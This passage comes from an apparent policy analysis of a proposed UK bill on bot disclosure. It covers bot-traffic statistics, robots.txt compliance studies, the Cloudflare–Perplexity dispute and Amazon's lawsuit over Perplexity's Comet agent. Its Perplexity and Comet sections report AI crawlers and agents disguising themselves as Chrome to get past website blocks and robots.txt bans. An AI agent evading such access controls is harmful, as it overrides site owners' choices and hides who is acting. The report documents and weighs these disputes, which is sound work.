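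However, the requirement could harm the archive. A newspaper that wants to block every bot that doesn't pay could easily block the archive's bot, which would leave gaps in the historical record. British copyright law already lets researchers copy works they can lawfully read for non-commercial text and data analysis, but that permission is of little use to the archive if the newspaper's server blocks its requests.

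Small research projects could also break the law by accident. A doctoral student who runs a script over 4,000 headlines may be copying systematically, and may never have heard of the register. The student is also far easier to find than the scraper abroad, because the requests come from a university address.

### Objections and replies

#### Enforcement abroad

Dennis told Pinsent Masons' news service that the effectiveness of any British measure would depend on enforcement, because scraping is global and often hard to trace. To punish a foreign scraper, a newspaper first has to show that a visitor was a bot. It then has to find out which company provided the connection and persuade that company to name its customer, who may be a reseller with customers of its own. If the newspaper does identify the scraper, a British court or regulator has to impose a penalty on a firm that may have no staff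 or money in Britain.

A failure at any of these steps ends the case. Dennis also warned that publishers could carry much of the burden while the worst operators remained hard to police.

New York's bill against hidden bots lets publishers seek an order making service providers name their customers, which would help trace the bots. Nobody has said whether Hinds's bill would do the same, and a British order might not bind a provider abroad.

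The backers don't seem to have directly answered the point about foreign operators. Hinds's nearest reply is that owners would have less reason to block every bot, which would make openness "the best route to access". This might persuade a small AI company that hides out of carelessness or caution and wants to stay on good terms with publishers, but it won't persuade an operator whose scraper already gets in by posing as a reader.

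The press release describes the bill as mainly aimed at operators who don't identify themselves. The bill's value depends heavily on how many of them would do so if the law required it, and its backers have published no estimate of that number.

#### The burden on honest operators

Companies that already name their bots would also have to register, and could be burdened by a problem they didn't cause. According to InPublishing, the News Media Association replies that disclosure "imposes little burden on bot operators" and points out that some responsible companies already do it. This argument is convincing for large companies such as Google and OpenAI.

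A small operator's costs would depend on what proof of identity the law required. Putting a name in a bot's user agent costs nothing, but if the law required something harder to forge, a two-person company might have to pay for its own block of internet addresses or set up Web Bot Auth signatures. A threshold based on the number of pages copied would exempt the smallest operators, but it would also give scrapers a reason to divide their work among many small companies.

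Operators that identify their bots could also lose access as a result. Hinds claimed in The House that honest operators stand to benefit because openness would set them apart from those who hide. That may be true for a search engine, which sends publishers readers in return. It is less likely for AI training, since most of the leading news sites that Buzzstream analysed already block at least one declared training bot. A company that declares "AI training" can expect many of them to refuse access or charge for it, while a rival that hides its purpose may get the same articles free. The law would remove that advantage only if hiding carried a real risk.

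#### Researchers, journalists and archives

Some people hide their bots for good reasons. Brown (2026) gives examples in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*, which discusses a similar bill in the US Congress. Journalists use automated tools to investigate companies without alerting them, and researchers use them to study discrimination and pricing. Security specialists use them to look for weaknesses in websites, and lawyers use them to collect evidence.

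Requiring bots to identify themselves would defeat the purpose of some research. To test whether a travel website charges people more in some postcodes than in others, a researcher's bot has to look like an ordinary customer from each postcode. If the bot says it is part of a pricing study, the website can show it the same price for every postcode, hiding any discrimination.

Hinds has not dealt with such cases in his public statements. He argues more generally that website owners should have the same control over who enters as "any high street retailer". Shops can throw people out, but they don't ask customers for their names and purpose at the door. Mystery shoppers and trading standards officers go in unannounced, which arguably benefits customers.

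Parliament could exempt research and journalism, but scrapers would then have a reason to call themselves researchers, and a website could not check the claim of a visitor it hadn't detected. Parliament might get round this by letting researchers register a study confidentially with a regulator and then visit websites without identifying themselves. The regulator would know who was responsible without the website being told. The bill's long title seems broad enough to allow this, though none of its backers appears to have proposed it.

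## How much newspaper traffic comes from bots

Whether Britain needs Hinds's bill depends partly on how many bots hide who runs them. Few newspapers publish figures on their visitors, but News UK's chief technology officer, Tom Jackson, gave some at a Press Gazette conference on 10 September 2026, a month before the letter. He said about a fifth of the traffic to News UK's websites over the previous six months was non-human. The company was blocking roughly a third of that as malicious, which Jackson put at 6% of all traffic, Tobitt reported.

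### News UK's count

In every 1,000 visits, those shares come to about:

| Visitor | Visits per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| People, as far as News UK can tell | 800 |
| Bots that News UK lets in | 140 |
| Bots that News UK blocks as bad | 60 |

Jackson was rounding, since a third of 200 is about 67, not 60. It is also unclear whether "traffic" means visits or requests. When a reader opens one article, their browser can send dozens of requests for photographs, adverts and fonts, while a scraper may request only the text. If News UK counted requests, bots probably make up more than a fifth of its visits.

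The publisher uses software from Netacea, a company that sells protection against bots, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *News UK finds one in five website visits came from bots*. In a case study of an unnamed newspaper group, Netacea (2025) says its software reads a website's logs, uses machine learning to judge what each visitor is trying to do, and blocks those that look malicious. The 6% is therefore based on many such judgements, some of which are wrong. A stricter setting would block more bots but also more readers.

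"Malicious" covers more than scraping. Bots also try stolen passwords on subscribers' accounts and search websites for security weaknesses, and Jackson does not seem to have said how much of the 6% was of each kind. Some of the bots in the 6% may even have given their real names. News UK first blocked known AI bots and let everything else through, then switched to an allow list, so that only bots it has approved have permission to scrape. It may count an AI company's unapproved bot as bad even if the bot gives its real name.

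The 140 bots it lets in probably include search engine crawlers, tools that check whether the site is working, and programs that fetch a headline and picture when somebody shares a link. Some may belong to AI companies with a licence, since News Corp has deals with OpenAI and Meta. Others may have looked suspicious, but not enough to block.

The figure of 800 people is the least certain in the table. It includes every visitor that the software did not identify as a bot, so it also includes any scraper with a good enough disguise. Jackson said the bot share was "significantly higher" when News UK first installed the software, and fell as its sites became "less of a target". Many scrapers may have given up, but some may have improved their disguises so that the software now counts them as readers, and the totals would look the same either way.

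### Fastly's 99%

Press coverage of Hinds's bill cited much higher figures from Fastly's *AI, Bots, and the Agentic Future of the Web* (2026), which says that 49% of web traffic comes from bots and that 99% of bot traffic is unwanted or unverifiable. Fastly delivers web pages for other companies and sells them protection against bots. Its report recommends several of its own products, and customers have more reason to buy them if nearly all bots are unwanted. But Fastly has a lot of data, because its security products protect more than 130,000 applications and inspect about 6.5 trillion requests a month. The report covers all of January 2026.

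Part of the gap between Fastly and News UK comes from whose traffic they measured. Fastly's customers include shops, travel companies and advertising firms, and its count includes requests to APIs, which are channels built for programs. In Fastly's report, publishers received 14% more human traffic than the global average, 22% less unwanted bot traffic and 587% more wanted bot traffic. Applying those differences to the global shares gives roughly 580 human requests per 1,000, 375 from unwanted bots and 45 from wanted ones. That makes about 90% of bot traffic on publishers' sites unwanted, compared with 99% globally.

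Bots' share of publishing traffic on Fastly's network is about twice what News UK reported. Some of the difference may be because News UK's figures date from after it tightened its defences against bots.

The two companies also define bad bots differently. News UK's 6% is what it blocks. Fastly keeps a list of bots it considers legitimate, calls those "wanted", and treats the rest as unwanted. OpenAI's GPTBot and Meta's AI crawler count as wanted, although most leading news sites block at least one training bot. A student's script for collecting headlines would probably count as unwanted, because Fastly couldn't confirm who ran it.

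The phrase "unwanted or unverifiable" comes from a blog post in which Fastly (2026) presented the report. A bot is unverifiable if nobody can check its identity, for instance because its operator, like many honest ones, hasn't published a list of addresses. Fastly's examples of unwanted bots include ordinary programs that fetch data through an API, as well as malicious scanners and bots with "deceitful user-agents", but it gives no separate figure for any of them. The 99% may therefore include many bots that deceive nobody. It may also omit some of the most obvious impostors, because Fastly's notes on method show that it left out those that were easy to identify, such as bots using the name of a company that publishes its addresses.

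Fastly's report for the third quarter of 2025 put bots at 29% of traffic. A rise of 20 percentage points by January seems too fast to come from new bots alone, so Fastly's customers, products or methods may also have changed.

Other companies that sell bot protection have published totals close to Fastly's latest one. Ticong's *Bots Now Outnumber Humans Online as Chrome Becomes Their Top Disguise* (2026) reports that the security company Thales counted 53% of web traffic in 2025 as bots and 40% as bad bots. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) puts the non-human share at more than half.

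| Count | Period | Bots per 1,000 | Bad or unwanted bots per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News UK's websites | Six months to September 2026 | 200 | 60 |
| Fastly, publishing only | January 2026 | About 420 | About 375 |
| Fastly, all customers | January 2026 | 490 | 480 |
| Fastly, all customers | Third quarter of 2025 | 290 | About 250 |
| Thales | 2025 | 530 | 400 |

News UK's count is the only one in the table that covers British newspapers alone.

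### How much of it is AI

Bots that openly work for AI companies made up 8% of wanted bot traffic in Fastly's data, or fewer than one in 1,000 of all requests. Undeclared bots run by AI companies or their suppliers would be counted among the unwanted bots or the human visitors.

TollBit, which measures AI bots on publishers' sites, found a larger share. Digiday reported that TollBit counted one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits in late 2025, up from one for every 50 in the second quarter. That is about 31 in every 1,000 visits by people and AI bots combined. TollBit sells publishers a paywall that charges AI bots for access, so it gains when publishers worry about scraping. Its sample may also include too many publishers that are already worried, because they have the most reason to use its services.

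TollBit's latest *State of the Bots* (2026) covers the first half of 2026. According to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* (2026), it draws on 3,906 publishers, and the typical European site had four times as many AI scrapes as the typical North American one. The reason for this difference seems to be unknown.

51Degrees, a company that identifies the devices visiting websites, found that Amazon's bot alone made about 4% of all web visits, according to MediaPost's *Chatbot Traffic Rises 60% YoY* (2026). That is more than TollBit found for all AI bots together a few months earlier. The two companies watch different websites, and they may also define AI bots differently, since Amazon's bot gathers pages for search as well.

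### Whether bots obey robots.txt

Researchers can test more directly whether bots obey robots.txt, because a website's log records which pages each named bot requested after the owner changed the rules. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) studied 130 bots that gave recognisable names when visiting 36 websites at their own university, Duke, in the United States, over 40 days.

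The main experiment used one website that attracted many bots and tested four versions of its robots.txt for two weeks each. The first version left almost everything open. The second asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, the third confined most of them to one section of the site, and the fourth banned most of them from every page. Eight bots, including Google's and Bing's search bots, were exempt from the two strictest versions, so the results show little about how search engines respond to a ban.

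Under the full ban, an obedient bot would request nothing except robots.txt itself. The researchers therefore scored each bot by the share of its requests that went to that file:

| Bot | Operator | Score under the full ban |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 20% |
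| Applebot | Apple | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 3% |
| Headless Chrome | Anyone who uses the software | 1% |

Apple had promised to obey robots.txt, but ByteDance had not. Headless Chrome is a version of the Chrome browser that runs without a visible window and is often used by scrapers. Across the different types of bot, the average score was 62% for the 30-second delay, 31% for the single-section rule and 26% for the full ban. The 62% figure overstates how much bots responded to the rule, since many already left at least 30 seconds between pages before they were asked to.

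There is also reason to be cautious about the perfect scores. When the rules confined GPTBot to one section, only 31% of its requests complied, and there is no obvious reason for it to obey a total ban but not a partial one. Of the 47 bots the researchers checked during the full ban, 15 never fetched robots.txt.

Kim and colleagues also describe an earlier and much smaller study, in which seven AI bots visited a test site. Six obeyed robots.txt, as their operators had promised. The seventh, Bytespider, did not obey it, and its operator had not promised that it would.

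These results date from before OpenAI changed its position on ChatGPT-User in December 2025. PPC Land (2026) reported that in the first half of 2026, TollBit found that ChatGPT-User had opened forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that named it in their robots.txt. Overall, about 15% of the AI page fetchers TollBit identified on European sites reached forbidden pages. TollBit counts every request for a forbidden page as a breach, even if the operator has openly said it doesn't consider itself bound by robots.txt.

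A low count doesn't prove that a bot behaves well either. Only 9% of the European sites ban Claude-User, Anthropic's equivalent of ChatGPT-User, so on the rest it has no ban to break. PPC Land makes the same point about the newer bots in general.

A bot can also disobey a newspaper's rules without deceiving it. ChatGPT-User identifies itself when it opens a forbidden page, which is how TollBit can count the visit. A disclosure rule would therefore give the newspaper no new information, and a newspaper that objects can already block the bot at the server.

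### Counting disguised bots

The Duke study comes closest to measuring how many bots use another company's name. Kim and colleagues noticed that nearly all of a well-known bot's requests usually come from one network. When at least 90% did, they treated the rest as possible impostors. They found possible impostors of 18 bots, but not many of each. These made up 33 of 9,103 visits for Googlebot (about four in 1,000) and 381 of 15,132 for the bot of Baidu, a Chinese search engine (about 25 in 1,000).

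The true number could be lower, because a company can use a second network for innocent reasons, or higher, because the university's security tools had probably removed some impostors before the researchers saw the logs. News sites may also attract more impostors than a university does.

Nobody seems to have a comparable figure for bots that pose as readers. In its case study of one publisher, Netacea found scrapers that imitated human visitors and changed their addresses, but it did not say how many. The Media Leader, a trade publication, pointed out that scraping firms working for AI companies would appear in 51Degrees' data either as other bots or as people. Detection software finds only the bots whose disguises fail. A website owner can sometimes catch a company by planting a page that no reader would find and checking whether the page's contents turn up in an AI product's answers, but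 this doesn't show how common disguise is.

Bots that conceal only their purpose are harder still to count, because nothing in their requests gives them away.

The traffic figures therefore can't show how many bots the bill would expose. The share of deceptive bots could be higher or lower than News UK's 6%, because that figure may include bots that give their real names and omits every scraper that passed as a reader. Measuring it would require a sample of visits for which somebody has independently established who was behind each one, not just a better count of total bot traffic.

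### The $1 billion scraping trade

Sales of scraped articles might give another measure of hidden copying, since someone has to copy the articles before brokers can sell them. Tobitt reported that Goldstein's $1 billion estimate relies on data from a company called Mordor. This is probably Mordor Intelligence, which sells estimates of market sizes. Press Gazette put the figure in quotation marks.

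The evidence that the trade exists is stronger than the evidence of its size. Goldstein's report named 21 firms that sell publishers' content and found more than 70 companies paying them, including IBM, Apple and Salesforce, according to Digiday's *New data shows publishers face growing AI bot, third-party scraper activity*. TollBit keeps a separate index of nearly 40 such firms.

But not all the firms on Goldstein's list disguise their bots, and some also do other business. You.com's bot appears under its own name in TollBit's figures on robots.txt, where its compliance was about as poor as ChatGPT-User's. You.com and Brave run search engines, and Bright Data collects information for many industries, including retail prices. If the $1 billion covers everything scraping firms sell, journalism may account for only a small part of it. Goldstein also argued that publishers should organise to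 sell to the same buyers, and a large market makes that advice more attractive.

### Server costs

Bots can cost more to serve than their share of traffic suggests. A news site keeps copies of popular articles on computers around the world (a cache), so most readers' requests never reach its main server. Bots that work through an archive request old articles that nobody has opened for months, and these have to come from the main server. In Fastly's data, bots made 47% of the requests that the cache could serve and 60% of those that went to the main server.

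The most specific figures on cost come from Netacea's case study of a large media group with several of Britain's biggest news sites. That description would fit News UK but also some of its rivals. Netacea's software classed 24% of the group's traffic as malicious. After it began blocking those bots, the group's use of Amazon Web Services, which rents out servers, fell by 24%.

Server bills probably don't always fall exactly in line with traffic, and Netacea does not explain why the two figures match. It also claims "potential savings" of £15 million a year. A 24% cut in server costs would save that much only if the publisher spent more than £60 million a year on servers, so the £15 million probably includes something else, perhaps an estimate of lost subscriptions or licence fees. Netacea sells the software, and nobody outside the two companies can check the figures without knowing who the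 publisher is.

Other accounts are vaguer. Akamai, which sells bot protection, writes in its customer story *The Telegraph Took Control Over AI Scrapers* that scrapers use up expensive server capacity, but it doesn't say how much. According to the official justification for New York's bill, publishers must spend millions of dollars on bandwidth and security, but the passage Tobitt quoted contains no measurement.

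### Lost readers

The usual evidence that publishers are losing readers is how rarely AI products send people to their sites. In TollBit's latest data, European publishers got one human visit for every 179 visits by AI bots. The publisher of Trusted Reviews, a product-testing site, told Press Gazette that the site's ratio for one week was one to 1,888. The readers who arrived spent 58% less time on the site than average.

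These ratios show that publishers get little in return for being scraped, but not how many people would have visited the site without the bots. Some users would have searched for the article and read it, while others would never have asked the question without an AI assistant. Jackson said News UK had not seen a "cliff edge" fall in traffic because of AI.

Researchers at Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School found that news publishers who blocked AI bots in robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, PPC Land reported. Traffic also fell in data from a panel of human web users, so the missing bots don't explain the whole drop. If AI bots were mainly taking readers away, blocking them should not have reduced human traffic. But robots.txt keeps out only the bots that obey it, so the result is weak evidence about readers lost to scrapers that hide.

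## Perplexity and the dispute over disguised bots

In August 2025 Cloudflare tested Perplexity, the AI search company, with pages planted on hidden websites, and accused it of disguising some of its bots. Three months later Amazon sued Perplexity over a different product, a web browser whose built-in AI agent looked to Amazon's website like an ordinary Chrome user. Perplexity rejected both accusations, and both times it mainly argued that a website should treat software acting for a person as it would treat the person.

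### Cloudflare's test

Some of Cloudflare's customers complained that Perplexity could still access their pages after they had banned its bots in robots.txt and blocked them at the server. Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe Cloudflare's investigation in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Cloudflare first confirmed that the blocks were stopping Perplexity's two declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. It then bought several new domain names and set up sites that no search engine had listed and nobody had a way to discover. Each site's robots.txt barred all bots from every page, and the server blocked both of Perplexity's declared bots.

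When Cloudflare's staff asked Perplexity about these sites, it gave detailed answers about their content. Cloudflare reported that after a site blocked the declared bot, requests arrived with the user agent of Chrome on a Mac, from addresses that were not on Perplexity's published list. When Cloudflare blocked those requests too, Perplexity used other websites and gave less specific answers.

Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million requests a day across its network from Perplexity's declared bot and 3 to 6 million from the disguised one. If those figures are right, the disguised bot made 11% to 23% of these requests, on tens of thousands of websites.

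The test is better evidence than the count, because Perplexity could hardly have described the hidden sites unless it, or somebody working for it, had fetched the pages. The count depends on Cloudflare correctly recognising one disguised visitor among all the others. Cloudflare used machine learning and network signals to do this, but did not publish enough detail for outsiders to check the match. It also sells protection against bots and had launched a campaign for publishers' control over AI bots a month earlier, so it stood to gain from the publicity.

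Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised bot for any customer that uses its rule against AI bots, including non-paying customers. It said its paid bot protection had already been catching this traffic.

Cloudflare also ran the test on ChatGPT. OpenAI's live-retrieval bot, ChatGPT-User, read robots.txt and stopped. When Cloudflare replaced the robots.txt ban with a block page, the bot stopped again, and no other visitor came in its place. Daring Fireball (2025), a technology blog, used this result to answer Perplexity's claim that Cloudflare didn't understand modern AI assistants, since a rival assistant had followed the websites' rules.

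That comparison is partly out of date, because ChatGPT-User no longer always obeys robots.txt. But ChatGPT-User still identifies itself, whereas Cloudflare accused Perplexity of returning under another name after being blocked, which would prevent a newspaper from recognising the bot and refusing it.

### Perplexity's reply

Perplexity replied in a post called "Agents or Bots? Making Sense of AI on the Open Web", which mainly argued that an AI assistant works differently from a crawler. A crawler gathers pages in bulk before anyone has asked for them. According to Contrary Research (2025), Perplexity said its assistant visits a page only when a person asks a question that needs it, and then writes a summary for that person. Perplexity objected to Cloudflare treating the 20 to 25 million declared requests as scraping, saying each had begun with a person's question.

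Fast Company Middle East pointed out that Perplexity did not deny that its agents ignore robots.txt. Perplexity defended the practice by arguing that a website that would show a page to a person should also show it to a bot sent by that person. Someone who asks an assistant for a hairdresser's opening hours wants the same fact as someone who looks up the page, and the hairdresser presumably wants both to have it.

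Perplexity also argued that if Cloudflare can't tell a helpful assistant from a malicious scraper, it shouldn't decide what counts as legitimate traffic. Montti, writing in Search Engine Journal, thought Perplexity made a strong case that Cloudflare was blocking legitimate visits. This is a serious concern because Cloudflare is so large that one mistaken classification can cut an assistant's users off from thousands of websites at once.

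Finally, Perplexity argued that most of the disguised traffic wasn't its own. iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion* reports its claim that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of BrowserBase, a service that runs web browsers for many companies' AI agents. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only for specialised tasks, making fewer than 45,000 requests a day. PC Gamer reported that Perplexity also offered an alternative explanation, that Cloudflare had wanted "a clever publicity moment" and singled out a customer whose name would help it get one.

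If the figure of 45,000 requests a day is right, Perplexity accounted for at most 1.5% of Cloudflare's lowest estimate of the disguised traffic. Neither company seems to have released records that would settle this. However, the mix-up would not explain how Perplexity knew what was on the hidden sites, and the requests from a few test questions could easily be among the 45,000. Perplexity's reply casts real doubt on the scale of the disguised traffic but does little to rebut the test's findings.

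The argument about users offers a reason for opening a page despite robots.txt, but not for identifying the bot as Chrome. Perplexity already had a name for visits that users start, Perplexity-User, and its declared bot was using that name millions of times a day.

### Amazon's lawsuit over Comet

Comet is Perplexity's web browser. It runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can find a product on Amazon and buy it through the user's account.

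Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop sending shopping agents about a year before the lawsuit. Perplexity agreed but later started again, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyers sent Perplexity a *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), telling it to stop disguising Comet as Chrome and to identify its agents openly. Amazon sued a few days later in a federal court in northern California.

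Amazon sued under two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and a similar Californian statute. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon's argument that a trespass involving "code rather than a lockpick" was no less unlawful. The company alleged that Comet sent the same user agent as Chrome, so Amazon could not tell when an AI agent was in a customer's account. It also claimed that Comet put customers' data at risk and gave them a worse shopping experience. It sought damages and an order blocking the agent.

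Perplexity argued in its legal defence that it never entered Amazon's computers. When a user tells the Assistant to look for an item, Comet requests the page from Amazon as any browser would. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send the user's computer instructions for the next step. According to PPC Land's report on Perplexity's appeal brief, Amazon's expert accepted that Perplexity's machines sent no requests directly to Amazon.

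Perplexity publicly called Amazon's warning letter bullying before the lawsuit began. Customer Experience Dive quoted it as saying that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor". Perplexity also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising business from customers who would rather not see the adverts.

The courts had made four decisions by early December 2026:

| Date | Court | Decision |
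|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2026 | District court | Ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon while the case continued, and to destroy the Amazon data they had collected |
| March 2026 | Ninth Circuit appeals court | Suspended that order during Perplexity's appeal |
| 4 August 2026 | Ninth Circuit, three judges | Cancelled the order and sent the case back to the district court |
| 10 September 2026 | Ninth Circuit | Refused Amazon's request to reconsider |

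#### The March order

Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws, according to Jones Day (2026), a law firm. She relied on Facebook v. Power Ventures, in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook, with users' permission, after Facebook told it to stop. On that reasoning, Comet's users couldn't authorise Perplexity to enter Amazon once Amazon had refused. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* that the order never took effect because the courts put it on hold while Perplexity appealed.

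At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the situation might be like a user handing Perplexity a key and Perplexity then going in. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent could ever have intent, which matters because the federal law covers only intentional access.

#### The August ruling

The appeals court rejected the view that Perplexity had used the user's access to enter Amazon's computers. The federal law applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without permission, and the judges decided that this has to be a person or a company. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their description of the Assistant as "a tool, not a person". They concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the tool's help. Perplexity had received screenshots and sent back instructions, which the judges did not regard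 as entering Amazon's computers. The claim under California law failed for the same reason.

The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the Act could expose ordinary people to prosecution for shopping with an agent, because the Act creates crimes as well as grounds for lawsuits. Courts usually read an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused. Judge Milan Smith added that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

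The judges did not decide whether Comet should have identified itself. The disguise could support Amazon's claims under these laws only if Perplexity itself was accessing Amazon's computers, and a truthful user agent would not have changed who was accessing them. The ruling therefore gives AI companies some protection from hacking claims, but no right to disguise their agents.

The judges also limited the ruling to the facts before them and left other kinds of legal claim open. They noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that courts may treat more autonomous agents differently. An agent that runs on its maker's computers would also be a harder case, because the maker's own machines would be contacting Amazon.

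#### After the ruling

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed a new version of its complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement was about how Comet reaches Amazon, the accusation could undermine the August ruling, which depended on Perplexity's servers having no direct contact with Amazon's. No court appears to have ruled on the new complaint yet.

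Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI agent made by Meta, the evening before. It complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and seemed to store customers' login details, and Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. When it launched Muse, Meta had said that the agent could not see passwords. Customers who sent Muse to shop on Amazon got a message saying that unauthorised agents broke the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon was now enforcing its contract with customers, an option the appeals judges had not ruled out.

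### Whether a user's agent must announce itself

Both disputes are about what a website is entitled to know about software that acts for one person. Amazon's first argument for disclosure is cost. It told the court that it had to build new systems to filter out Comet's traffic, and it earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. Perplexity mocked Amazon by replying that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see the adverts, but in doing so it also conceded that agents are worth less to a website that depends on advertising. An owner that loses money on agents may want to charge them or turn them away, and it has to recognise them to do either.

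Amazon also compares shopping agents with food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which deal openly with restaurants and airlines. The comparison is more convincing for a company that places orders from its own machines than for Comet, where the customer's own browser visits the shop from the customer's account. Perplexity preferred a comparison with Apple's Safari browser, which fills in an address and card details at the checkout. Amazon replied that the Assistant does much more than that, and the appeals judges did not choose between the two.

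Another reason for disclosure is that one company's software acts for all its users at once. A fault in an agent could cause thousands of bad orders in an afternoon, whereas a shopper who misreads a price makes only one. The shop would need to know that the orders had a common cause and whom to call.

The opposing argument is that people should be free to choose their own tools. They don't ask a shop's permission before using a price comparison site or having a friend buy something for them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supported Perplexity in court. They said in their brief that the Assistant analyses a page the browser has already displayed on the user's computer, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). If so, a duty to announce the Assistant is partly a duty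 to tell a shop what happens on the customer's own screen.

An agent that identifies itself may also be blocked. Amazon said that an identifying user agent would allow it to block the Assistant, according to SCC Online's *U.S. Court of Appeals dissects why an AI agent doesn’t “access” a website*. By March 2026 Amazon had blocked dozens of outside agents, including ChatGPT. Blocking rival agents that identify themselves could also help Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, which had brought in nearly $12 billion in extra annualised sales the year before.

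Perplexity sees discrimination in what Amazon would call setting terms. The companies disagree about when a business may refuse a customer because of the customer's software, and a disclosure rule alone wouldn't settle that. A law could require agents to identify themselves and also forbid the most powerful websites from refusing them without a good reason, but neither company appears to want both rules.

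Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, thinks websites need the power to keep out hostile visitors but expects them to claim more of it than they need. In his view, if websites put more of their restrictions into contracts, people could break the law by accident unless they checked the rules of every site they visited.

### A subscriber, an agent and a paywall

Suppose a newspaper subscriber asks an agent like Comet's to summarise a paywalled article on the budget. She is logged in, so the newspaper's server sends the page to her browser. The agent sends a screenshot of the page to the AI company's servers and shows her the summary.

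The argument from cost is weak here. Serving one page costs almost nothing, and she has already paid for it through her subscription. The newspaper might lose a little advertising revenue if the agent opened the page and nobody looked at it.

The newspaper's right to set terms matters more. A subscription is a contract, so the newspaper could ban automated tools in its terms, much as Amazon does. But it can't enforce the ban against an agent it can't detect. If it did detect one, the person in breach would be a paying reader who had probably never read the terms, and few newspapers would want to sue that reader.

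A better reason for the newspaper to want disclosure is that a copy of the article has left her computer. Perplexity says it uses Comet's screenshots only to carry out the user's task or fix errors, and deletes them within 30 days. The newspaper can't check this, and may not know that a copy exists. A less careful company could keep the articles its users open and use them to answer other people's questions, so that one subscription supplied thousands of people who hadn't paid. A subscriber who reads the article herself creates no such risk. Perplexity ignores this difference when it says a website should treat the agent like the person.

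The subscriber's freedom to choose her tools still matters. If she has poor eyesight, she may be able to read the newspaper only through her AI agent, and blocking it would take away access she had paid for. A newspaper that sold its own AI summaries would also have a motive to block rival agents. She could switch newspapers, though, more easily than most shoppers could replace Amazon. Newspapers want to keep their subscribers, so some would probably admit her agent if they could trust the AI company not to store the article.

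Disclosure might also help her if the agent runs on the AI company's computers and logs in with her password. The newspaper would see her account in use from a data centre, which could suggest that her password was stolen. If it knew an agent was logging in, it would have less reason to lock the account.

If she has no subscription, however, the newspaper's paywall would block her from reading the article. Under Perplexity's principle, an agent acting for her would have no better claim to it than she does.

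A disclosure duty based on these differences would fall on the company that receives the article, not on the subscriber. The company would have to tell the newspaper who it was, what it would do with the article and how long it would keep it, but it wouldn't need to name the subscriber. Hinds's bill might work this way if an agent's maker counts as its operator, which remains unclear.

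## The New York and congressional bills against stealth bots

Hinds's bill has no published text, but two American bills with much the same aim do. New York's legislature passed one in June 2026, and three members of Congress introduced the other in July. Both target "stealth" bots, which don't disclose who runs them and why. Neither had become law by early December 2026.

### New York's Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act

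Michael Gianaris, a senior Democrat in the State Senate, introduced the New York bill on 16 April. The Senate passed it on 2 June, according to FastDemocracy's *S 9934* (2026), and the Assembly passed it three days later. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites* (2026) was premature, because the governor, Kathy Hochul, still had to sign the bill. The headline was also too broad, because the bill would not stop bots that identified themselves from scraping news sites.

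The New York State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026) covers only news. To qualify, a website or broadcaster must do the kind of work newspapers traditionally do and spend substantial money on original content. It must also publish at least monthly, have a process for correcting errors, and reach at least 1,000 people a month in New York State. Its owner can be based anywhere. The Guardian and the Daily Mail almost certainly reach that many people in New York, so the act could protect some of the papers that wrote to Burnham.

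A bot that visits one of these sites would have to use a user agent that accurately names the software, its version and the company behind it. The bot would also have to tell the publisher its purpose, including everything the content "could be used for", in a format the publisher can read. A bot that broke either rule would be a stealth crawler.

Running a stealth crawler violates the act only if the operator does it in a way that would damage or burden the news site, or otherwise cause economic harm. The act doesn't define economic harm or set a minimum burden. Under the act, once a court finds a violation, nobody has to prove that anyone was injured. The most likely reading is that the state must show that the bot behaved in a harmful way, for example by making thousands of requests a minute, but doesn't need a newspaper's accounts to show what it lost.

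Only the state's attorney general could sue under the act, for an injunction (a court order to stop) and penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. The first version, which the New York State Senate printed in April, would have let publishers sue for their actual losses or $10,000 per violation, whichever was greater, plus legal fees. Lawmakers removed that right in May but left publishers a way to find out who runs an anonymous bot.

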